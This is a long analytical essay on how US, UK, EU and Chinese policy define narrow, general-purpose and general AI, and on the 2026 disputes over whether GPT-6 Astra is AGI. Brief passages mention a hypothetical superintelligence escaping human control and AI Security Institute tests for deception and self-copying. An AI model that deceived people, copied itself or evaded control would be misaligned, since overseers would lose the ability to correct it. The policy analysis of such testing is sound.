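The National Science and Technology Council updated the plan in June 2019 but kept most of the original text. It reprinted the passage on narrow and general AI almost unchanged, with Watson and AlphaGo as the examples and general AI "still decades away". The council added new material in shaded boxes. In one, it wrote that "much of the current progress" had been in specialised, well-defined tasks, whereas the 2016 plan had said "virtually all progress". Its examples of recent advances were all narrow tasks: classifying genetic sequences, sharing out radio frequencies, interpreting medical images and grading cancers. The goal, called "general-purpose AI" in the box, was still a system with the flexibility and versatility of human intelligence.

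The meaning changed four years later, in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Arati Prabhakar, who had presented the three waves of AI when she ran DARPA, now chaired the council. The update no longer divides AI into narrow and general, and its passage on general-purpose AI no longer mentions human intelligence or describes such AI as decades away. The council wrote that most research so far had been on individual tasks and that more work was needed to move "toward the vision of general-purpose AI".

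In 2019 the council wrote that many AI algorithms were ultimately meant to address open challenges with "human-like solutions". In 2023 it kept most of the sentence but replaced those words with "general-purpose systems".

The council also described foundation models as a step towards general-purpose AI. Developers train these models on large amounts of unlabelled data and can then adapt them to many fields, such as law, healthcare and science. The council gave GPT-4 and BERT as examples of such language models. Google had released BERT in October 2018, eight months before the 2019 update. By the council's later account, one of the systems that led towards general-purpose AI therefore already existed when the council reprinted the old passage.

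Much of this was rapid progress, but the goal had also become easier. In the 2023 passage, the council dropped its earlier expectations about transfer and interactive learning, and sought only a model that engineers could adapt to many domains, for example by fine-tuning it. Over seven years, its focus had shifted from how to build a general system to how to make fairly general ones reliable. Most of the 2023 passage is about faults in existing models, such as invented facts, biases, weak privacy and vulnerability to attack.

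The next administration wanted a new plan, so in April 2025 the office that coordinates federal computing research asked in NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025) how to rewrite the 2023 update to secure the United States' lead in AI. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the new plan would cover federal research over the next three to five years. This was a shorter horizon than in 2016, when the case for public funding was based on a goal that most researchers thought was decades away.

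The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, describes the research plan as forthcoming. The Action Plan concentrates on building data centres, removing regulations and exporting American technology. It calls the most powerful systems "frontier" models and recommends that the government test them for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Officials can run these tests without deciding whether a model is general AI.

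### Definitions in American laws and bills

Congress came close to using the original distinction. In December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell and others introduced a bill to set up a federal advisory committee on AI. The bill, which did not pass, defined both narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its definition of AGI resembled the one in the council's 2016 companion report, but it required a machine to be at least as advanced as a person in "cognitive, emotional, and social" behaviour, so strong reasoning alone would not have been enough.

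Later rules classified models by the computing power used to train them. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations (additions and multiplications) training will take from the size of the model and the amount of data. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower. A specialised model might help someone design a dangerous virus even if it was trained with far less computing power than a large chatbot. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

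California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" by both its breadth and the computing power used to train it. The model must be a foundation model, which the Act describes as trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its training must also have taken more than 10^26 operations. A huge model that only predicted the weather would therefore fall outside the law.

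In the same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for federal testing. They also used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which systems the programme would cover, but they returned to the comparison with people to define "artificial superintelligence", a risk the testers should consider. Such a system would work independently for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that escaped human control. This human standard, at least for breadth and skill, is close to what many researchers call AGI.

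Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does appear in one federal law. The defence authorisation act for 2026, passed in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee to study, among other things, technologies that could lead to AGI. A vague term causes fewer problems in an order to study something than in a rule with penalties, because nobody has to prove in court that a particular system fits the term.

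### British policy from 2018 to 2024

The UK government replied to the Lords report in June 2018 with *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), which addressed the committee's 74 recommendations on subjects such as data, visas, broadband and the health service. The response did not discuss the difference between narrow and general AI, and the committee had made no recommendation about it. Ministers agreed with the committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation" would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should each deal with AI in their own sector. This arrangement suits narrow systems. A medical regulator can assess a program that reads X-rays, and a financial regulator can assess one that approves loans, but neither is the obvious regulator for a model that does both.

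The one dispute over a definition in the response concerns weapons. The Ministry of Defence counted a military system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Lords committee objected that most other governments used less demanding definitions and that Britain risked stumbling through a "semantic haze". The ministry replied that it had "no plans to change the definition". The committee's concern was justified, because a definition that requires understanding can exclude every existing weapon, however independently it chooses a target. The committee's own definition of general AI was so demanding that it had a similar effect.

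In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the UK government accepted that no definition of AI suits every purpose, according to a law firm's summary, CMS Law-Now's *National AI strategy step change for the AI economy in the UK* (2021). It settled on machines that do tasks for which people normally need intelligence, especially machines that learn the tasks from data, which is close to the Lords committee's definition. The strategy also has a short passage on long-term safety, in which ministers promised to take seriously the risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system whose goals conflict with what people want. They added that central government would consider "narrow and more general AI" as a top-level security issue.

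The word "more" is a small but useful change because it makes generality a matter of degree. The strategy describes AI becoming more general while people use it in more domains, and officials are to track both trends. In the strategy, ministers also reopened the question of regulation by promising to test their policy of leaving AI to sector regulators. One alternative was a set of rules for all sectors. However, the strategy does not define AGI or give any sign by which an official could recognise its approach.

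In October 2023, before a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the UK's Government Office for Science argued that officials should not organise their work around AGI. Its paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, is labelled "Not a statement of government policy" and drew on interviews with more than 50 experts. Their estimates for the first AGI ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. They also disagreed about what would count as AGI, so the office expected people to dispute whether any future system had met the threshold. It warned that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it.

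The office mainly argued that a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, "not the breadth of tasks" at which it matches people. A future model that far exceeds people in some areas but lags behind in others could be dangerous, even if most people would not call it AGI. The office concluded that a focus on AGI "may not be productive".

This is right about individual dangers. A program that can find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software is a threat whether or not it can do anything else. But breadth affects risk in other ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reasonably expected that people would use a general-purpose agent in ways nobody had anticipated, which makes it harder to test in advance. An economy can also absorb the automation of one occupation more easily than the automation of many at once. The office itself relied on breadth when it defined its subject, frontier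 AI, as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and match or exceed the most advanced existing models.

The governments at Bletchley Park, including those of the United States and China, adopted nearly the same description of frontier AI and added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". In February 2024 British ministers formally distinguished highly capable general-purpose AI from highly capable narrow AI, such as models for biology. This revived the older distinction between general and narrow AI, except that general-purpose models did not have to match people at most tasks, and a narrow system could be as serious a concern as a broad one.

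A few days earlier, the House of Lords had returned to the subject in its Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), which called language models "a type of general purpose AI" that could do "a surprisingly wide range of economically useful tasks". Its list of key terms includes foundation models and frontier AI but not narrow AI or AGI. The committee expected language models to have effects comparable to the invention of the internet. It thought a catastrophe that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain was unlikely within three years but could not rule one out. It wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models.

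The 2024 committee's specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge. The 2018 committee had cited only his evidence, which was about conscious machines, when it reported "little to no progress" in general AI. The two reports do not directly contradict each other, because the 2024 committee did not claim that language models were conscious or equal to people. But the 2018 committee had no good category for a machine that could adapt to many tasks without resembling a person. By 2024, members had a name for such machines and devoted a whole inquiry to them.

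### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed legal definition of general-purpose AI. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a program for ranking job applicants would face strict requirements and a spam filter almost none. This approach works less well for a language model, which can do both tasks. National governments and the European Parliament therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations.

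Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do. The model must display "significant generality", be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and be possible to build into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies however a company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models still used only for research or prototypes. It gives training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, which includes learning to predict the next word, as a typical case.

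The Act's definition does not refer to people. It uses the word "competently" but does not require a model to be at least as good as the median skilled adult, which is the standard for the Competent level in DeepMind's grid. It also does not require a model to learn after training or carry knowledge from one task to another. A program that could do fifty unrelated kinds of task but never learn another would probably qualify under the Act, although it fell between the two American definitions of 2016.

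The Act separates the model from the products that companies build with it. Suppose a shop buys access to a large language model and uses it only to sort complaints from other email. The product does one job, but the model is still general-purpose, and its developer still has duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on the model, adopting a copyright policy, and publishing a summary of the training data. The shop's duties depend on what it uses the product for. European law can therefore treat the same software as general at one level and narrow at another, which the reports of 2016 and 2018 could not do.

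"Significant generality" and "a wide range" are still vague, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. Under their rule of thumb, a model is probably general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A draft in April had proposed 10^22, and the tenfold difference shows how much judgement went into the number. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions because the Act's wording takes precedence over the rule.

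The Commission's own examples show how the rule works:

- **A chess engine.** A model trained to play chess does not generate language, images or video, so it fails the rule of thumb however much computing power went into it. It also fails the Act's definition, because it performs one task.
- **A speech transcriber.** The guidelines describe a model trained with 10^24 operations to turn speech into text. It uses ten times the threshold and produces text, so it passes both parts of the rule of thumb. But it can only transcribe, which is a narrow set of tasks, so the Commission treats it as an exception and does not count it as general-purpose.
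- **A language model.** A model trained with 10^24 operations on a broad range of text from the internet also passes both parts. It can summarise, translate, answer questions and write code, so there is no reason to make an exception, and it counts as general-purpose.

The transcriber and the language model use the same amount of computing power and both produce text. They differ in the number of distinct tasks they perform, and the Act has no method for counting tasks. The lack of such a method also made Watson hard to classify. The Commission's examples are easy to judge, but a model that transcribed, translated and summarised speech would be harder.

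Some existing models also fall near the threshold. For models of this type, a common estimate of the number of operations, which the guidelines also use, is

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of words or fragments of words (or other items, such as image patches) that the model processes in training.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Items in training (billions) | Estimated operations | Above 10^23? |
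|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 1.2 | about 520 | 4 × 10^21 | No |
| Llama 2, smallest version | 7 | 2,000 | 8 × 10^22 | No |
| Llama 2, next version | 13 | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3 × 10^23 | Yes |

Meta trained the two versions of Llama 2 on the same text, and users can give both the same kinds of task, though the larger one does them somewhat better. DeepMind's researchers put Llama 2 in the general column of their grid without distinguishing the versions, but only the larger one exceeds the European threshold. Gato can perform hundreds of tasks, but its training used only about a twenty-fifth of the computation set as the threshold. The Commission could still make an exception and classify Gato or the smaller Llama 2 as general-purpose, but a company that relied on the threshold alone would conclude that it had no duties.

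The Act adds stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks serious enough to affect public health, safety or society across the Union. Their developers must test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model belongs in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the Act compares models with one another. The law presumes that a model meets this condition if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also place a model in the group for other reasons, such as its test results or its number of business users.

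### International reports and the Chinese phrase

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, also uses the middle category of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed deep learning, chairs it. The first full edition, in January 2025, explained that it focused on general-purpose AI because several existing models already met its definition of the term, whereas AGI was a possible future system that would equal or surpass people at almost all mental tasks. The second edition, in February 2026, kept the term. Focusing on general-purpose AI let experts who disagreed about AGI jointly assess existing models.

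The distinction is harder to make in Chinese. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) is the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence". But *tongyong* means "for general use" and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", so the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", as it does in Chinese translations of the EU's AI Act.

The ambiguity matters because the phrase appears in high-level Chinese policy. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, an environment that encourages innovation, and care in preventing risks. An English reader who takes the phrase to mean AGI will conclude that China's leaders had set out to build a machine equal to people. If it means general-purpose AI, they wanted Chinese companies to make good language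 models.

The next month, Beijing's city government issued a policy that mostly supports the second reading. Its title contains the same phrase, and most of its 21 measures are about computing power, training data, large models and places to use them. But it also encourages research on robots that learn through a body and on systems modelled on the brain, as new routes to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which makes more sense if the phrase means AGI. Officials may not have needed to choose between the two meanings, since both led them to fund the same laboratories. Foreign governments have more reason to care about the difference, because a translator's choice of English phrase can make an industrial policy look like a race to human-level AI.

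### The Lords debates of 2026

English speakers can be just as unclear. In the House of Lords debate *AI Systems* (2026), on 8 January, Viscount Camrose asked for a shared definition of AGI, complaining that governments, companies and researchers used the term for "a huge variety of different things". He argued that without an internationally accepted definition, regulation would "always lag behind capability". Camrose had been the minister for AI in October 2023, when the Government Office for Science advised against focusing on AGI.

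The debates that followed gave him some support. On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected "superintelligence". In the exchange published by the House of Lords (2026), Lord Tarassenko cited the new international report's finding that general-purpose AI was improving faster than expected, then asked about progress towards "general-purpose superintelligent AI". Lord Ranger equated artificial general intelligence with "the singularity", which usually means the point when machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. He reported that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Peers were using at least four terms for future AI, and listeners could easily mistake a forecast about one for a forecast about another.

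The minister, Lord Leong, did not define any of them. He replied that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had carried out more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months for abilities such as deceiving people and self-copying without human help. This approach, which the Government Office for Science had recommended, weakens Camrose's argument. The EU also regulated general-purpose models without agreeing on what AGI is. A shared definition would be essential only if a law or treaty had provisions that depended on what counts as AGI, such as a ban on building it.

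Tarassenko had suggested something similar on 29 January, using DeepMind's levels to divide up regulation. He thought sector regulators, such as the one for medicines and medical devices, could keep overseeing narrow AI, even systems he considered superhuman, such as AlphaFold. He said general AI was "still only at level 1", roughly the ability of an unskilled person, but he expected the next generation of models to reach level 2. He wanted the government to consult on regulating such systems before they arrived, and to consider making companies open their models to safety tests, which were then voluntary.

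This was the clearest use of the narrow–general distinction in British policy since 2018, because each category would have had its own kind of regulator. It also improved on the Lords report by allowing for general AI to arrive in stages. But the levels would be hard to enforce, because DeepMind's researchers had not fixed the list of tasks. The level 1 rating came from a 2023 paper and was more than two years old by the time of the debate. Tarassenko also spoke of "narrow AGI" and "general AGI", although DeepMind's researchers used "AGI" only for the general column.

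### What the change gained and lost

Lawmakers gained a category they could apply to existing machines. Under the Lords definition of 2018, a company could have argued indefinitely, and correctly, that its model lacked some human capacity. The number of operations used in training is much harder to dispute. A developer usually knows the figure before training ends, so officials can require safety work before a model goes on sale. Developers also have no reason to exaggerate the figure, because a high one mostly brings extra duties, whereas claims about AGI attract investors, as the Government Office for Science pointed out.

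The main weakness of computing power as a measure is that it reflects the resources used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. As training methods improve, developers can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also improve a model's results after training by giving it more time to reason or a better harness. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC games depended heavily on its harness, although the number of operations used to train it was the same.

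A different problem with counting tasks is that the category has no upper limit. GPT-3 could not reliably add two five-digit numbers, while Claude Fable 5.2 can complete about two-fifths of a varied set of paid freelance projects. Both are general-purpose models. European law separates them only through the stricter group for systemic risk, and American rules only through the number of operations. Neither distinction is much help to a government trying to judge whether AI could soon replace most office workers, because that depends on how machines compare with people. The 2016 definition covered that comparison, as well as whether a system could keep learning, which matters a great deal in a job.

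Defining "frontier" models by comparison with the best existing ones avoids a fixed number, but it means a model can stop counting as frontier without becoming any safer. A model that counted in 2023 would not count today, even if it was dangerous enough to need testing then. Its abilities are the same, and far more people can now obtain something like it.

Lawmakers could reduce these problems by using computing power only to decide which models to examine, and basing the stricter rules on the results. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the EU's authority to add models to its high-risk group both partly take this approach. It would bring back the testing difficulties that computing thresholds were supposed to avoid, including how to choose tasks, compare models with people and account for the effect of the harness, but only for the few models above the threshold.

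## The arguments over whether general AI has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the era of AGI had begun. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on the social network X that "AGI has arrived". Many researchers disagreed, but their reasons differed.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

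Brockman's wording varied. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that he said "Welcome to the AGI era" near the end of the launch briefing. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes a more cautious remark, that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said the model that crossed "most people's AGI threshold" might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one.

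His colleagues gave other answers. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a week earlier that the company had not quite reached AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought OpenAI had come 80 percent of the way.

Huang spoke without qualification, but he had made similar claims before. In March, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed (Fortune, 2026). Fridman had proposed an unusual test of whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to TechSpot, on an earnings call shortly before Astra's launch, Huang called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI for certain tasks is hard to distinguish from narrow AI.

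In September, neither man said how anyone could check his claim. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) credits Brockman with one of OpenAI's definitions, systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans this meant, at which tasks and with which tools. OpenAI's charter is more specific, defining AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra seems well short of that, since it matched professionals on about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

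Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, applied a stricter standard. He told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched every human cognitive ability, and that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. He is probably right that people will find some, because even the best models still misread some simple pictures. Such a failure would disqualify Astra as general AI under the Lords committee's definition, which requires every human capacity, but would matter much less under the 2016 plan's, which requires only a broad range.

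The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra a genuine advance. He was pleased that it wrote down symbolic models of the ARC games while playing them, because he had argued for years that AI needed such models. But he did not accept success at those games as proof of AGI, and he expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his sharper reply to Huang, whom he accused of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

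### The AGI Society's comparison and the ten tasks

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research body associated with the annual AGI conference, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed from Turing's onward. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), accepts that no test has general support. Astra scored well in some areas, including 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6 percent on tasks that involve operating a computer. But some of the older tests need a robot, and the society had evidence on Turing's imitation game only from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed parts of general intelligence. The comparison therefore neither proves nor refutes Brockman's claim.

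The society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the launch, OpenAI released a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Independent experts had yet to examine it when the society published its comparison. OpenAI said a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then put it into a form that a computer could check. A claim about Astra has to rest on what Astra itself can do, even if a company's systems together cover a great many abilities.

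The most concrete test in the comparison comes from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024), they listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Brundage expected AI to manage this by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if it does, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it does not.

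| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and answer questions about the characters | Ordinary adult |
| Do the same with a new novel, including what the text only implies | Ordinary adult |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
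| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert |
| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Best in the world |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | Best in the world |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Best in the world |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Best in the world |

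The bet's rules prohibit using ten completely separate systems, but they allow engineers to adapt the systems to each task, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The 2016 task force might have called that significant re-engineering. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they did not want the bet to depend on advances in robots.

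On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten tasks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judges have not yet ruled on any of them. On two tasks, AI has come quite close. Several models have learned ARC's hidden games without instructions, but those are small grid games, and the bet covers almost any video game. For proofs, Marcus and Brundage suggested a trial in which the system would have to correctly convert all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. OpenAI's account of Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that this may be within reach. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November may be as important as most Nobel-winning work, but a mathematician guided its early stages, and the bet allows little or no human involvement.

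The pass mark is very high. A system must do eight of the ten tasks, but only six are at the level of an ordinary adult or an expert, so it must do at least two of the four that test the limits of human ability. Almost nobody could pass. Forrester, a consultancy, complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and points out that Marcus had already helped write a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult. The complaint is fair because a system that failed might still be as general as any person, though one that passed would very probably be general.

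### The case that language models are already general

Some researchers thought general AI had arrived years before Astra. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, that current language models were the first true examples of AGI, though flawed ones. They compared the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and far worse than later computers, but it was already general-purpose because engineers could program it to do many different kinds of calculation, which they could not do with earlier machines.

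Their main premise is that these models can do things that nobody directly trained them to do. A language model learns only to predict the next word, but doing that well takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. People can ask a machine that has mastered language to do an open-ended range of other things.

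One objection is that language and thought are separate in people. Some patients with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language from reasoning so cleanly. This seems a good answer, because a machine need not be organised like a brain to have the same range of abilities.

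A more serious problem is that a model can attempt a task and still fail at it. GPT-3 would try to add two five-digit numbers, but it usually gave the wrong answer. If attempting a task is enough, the models of 2023 were plainly general and even GPT-2 was fairly general, but if a system has to do the tasks competently, the 2023 models were general over a much smaller range. The comparison with ENIAC makes the claim look stronger than it is, because a correct program on ENIAC gave a correct answer whenever the hardware worked, whereas a language model could fail even when its instructions were clear. By late 2026 this objection was much weaker for text, mathematics and code.

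Four researchers at the University of California San Diego made a more careful case in a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (ability in several domains) and depth (doing well in them).

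They first reject conditions for general intelligence that no person could meet. Nobody knows everything or can do every mental task, and experts make mistakes in their own fields. They also argue that a machine does not need a body to be intelligent, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech and was no less intelligent for it. Critics often object that language models make up facts, but people have false memories too.

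Chen and colleagues then judge machines by the kind of evidence that people use to judge one another, which they divide into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the real people. The second tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third consists of revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. The researchers conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too. Because this last claim is conditional, even Yann LeCun, who denies that people have general intelligence, could accept it.

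Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs that contained people from those that didn't. The pigeons could then sort new pictures, but nobody concludes that they could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with human judges about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

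The news experiment is a better example than the pigeons because it identifies a difference in process that would cause trouble elsewhere, such as in medical diagnosis. The pigeons had one skill, so they mainly show that one skill is poor evidence of others. Chen and colleagues rely on a very wide range of skills, which would take a great many separate tricks to produce without any general ability.

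Quattrociocchi and colleagues also weaken their own case by appealing to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the original standard. That definition counts only the rewards an agent earns, so a language model's internal processes matter only when they affect its results. Some of their evidence about results is also outdated. They described AI's mathematical successes as isolated problems solved by recombining known techniques, but they wrote this before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

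*Turing cycles* (2026) raises a different objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. General intelligence is an everyday description that fits nearly every adult, while artificial general intelligence has become a technical term with many stricter meanings, such as OpenAI's requirement that a system outperform people at most paid work. An ordinary adult has general intelligence but could not do most of the jobs in an economy, so one could accept everything in the *Nature* comment about general intelligence and still deny that any model meets OpenAI's requirement.

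### Abilities that critics consider missing

Critics probably mention the lack of lasting learning most often. Forrester, which thinks that a modest form of AGI has arrived, concedes that Astra's learning in the ARC games "dies with the run". OpenAI has partly worked around this by letting the model keep notes during a long programming job and search through earlier parts of it, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*. But notes have drawbacks. Brockman told Stratechery that staff had spent much of the year writing instructions to teach models the company's methods, and that some of these now made Astra perform worse. An employee would normally stop following written advice they had outgrown.

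A defender can reply that people with severe amnesia cannot form new long-term memories, yet many of them reason and converse well, and nobody says they have lost their general intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who defines intelligence as including lasting learning. It does not help much against definitions based on work, because severe amnesia makes most jobs impossible. It also fails against Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which requires a system to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created, unless learning that disappears after each session counts.

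Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how much data and computing power the models need. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. By common estimates, a child hears around 100 million words before the teenage years, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion words and word fragments, about 3,000 times as many.

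Bach is right about Astra's training, which was extravagant, but Astra then learned quickly about each ARC game. ARC Prize found that it usually needed fewer actions than the human baseline. Under Chollet's measure, the earlier training would count as prior knowledge and lower Astra's score. For a user who wants a new task done, however, only the learning after training matters. Bach's standard is a reasonable one for intelligence, but it measures efficiency rather than breadth, and a system that needed a million times as much data as a child could still end up with the same range of abilities.

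Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, says Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and he told Musser that it lacks a creative spark. Results in mathematics make this hard to maintain as a general claim. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Astra also improved part of a result on large gaps that nobody had improved in more than 80 years.

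Most human mathematicians only combine existing techniques for most of their careers, and few people would deny them general intelligence. A critic could still object that the model did no more than this, and the objection is stronger outside mathematics. Developers can reward a model for finding a proof because a computer can check it, but no program can reliably recognise a great novel. Marcus expects recent models to do best in fields where someone can check the answer, and most of their striking discoveries so far have been in such fields.

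Unreliability is the weakness with the clearest practical effects. Huxiu reports that Astra can complete tasks of about 12 hours on its own with a 50 percent success rate, but tasks of only 70 minutes with an 80 percent success rate. Huxiu also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself, a far smaller business than Fridman's billion-dollar company. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without question and lost $62,000 in four months.

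People are unreliable too, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a sensible shopkeeper who once forgot to pay the rent would take care not to forget again. A system that does not learn from its mistakes will go on making them, so the problems with learning and reliability are connected. Neither problem would make a system narrow in the 2016 sense, because it could still attempt many kinds of task, but they explain why someone could reasonably refuse to call it equal to a person.

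### Whether sceptics keep raising the standard

People who say general AI has arrived often argue that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Playing chess and holding a conversation both once seemed to need real thought. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean what he would call superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious. Forrester agrees that sceptics have moved the definition of AGI towards superintelligence, and urges them to accept that AGI is here and "barely competent".

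Sceptics reply that the earlier tests were poor measures of general intelligence. People assumed a machine would need broad intelligence to play chess well because good human players have it. Deep Blue won by examining enormous numbers of positions, which showed the assumption was wrong. It would have been silly to keep calling chess a test of general intelligence after that, whatever anyone had said beforehand.

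Both sides are right about some cases. A change of test seems justified when its supporters can explain how a machine passed without the ability the test was meant to detect. It looks like an excuse when they object only because a machine passed. Deep Blue clearly fits the first description, as does Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting gullible judges. GPT-4.5's result is harder to dismiss this way because the model could also do much of what it talked about. The ARC games fall in between, since developers can train models on similar games but nobody has shown that this accounts for the near-perfect scores.

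Some of the old standards were demanding. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, tell a joke, "play office politics" and grease a car. Current models can do the first two, but it is much less certain that they can do the others, and a machine that could do all four would still impress most sceptics. AI has also not yet met Mark Gubrud's 1997 standard of replacing people across industry and the military.

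Some people have lowered the standard for general AI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that companies and some researchers no longer require flexible, adaptable intelligence, and instead accept high benchmark scores or the ability to do a share of paid work. Forrester's definition illustrates the problem. Its first stage, "competent AGI", requires a system to work effectively only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is much as the 2016 task force described narrow AI. Forrester wrote its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, so nobody can accuse it of changing them afterwards.

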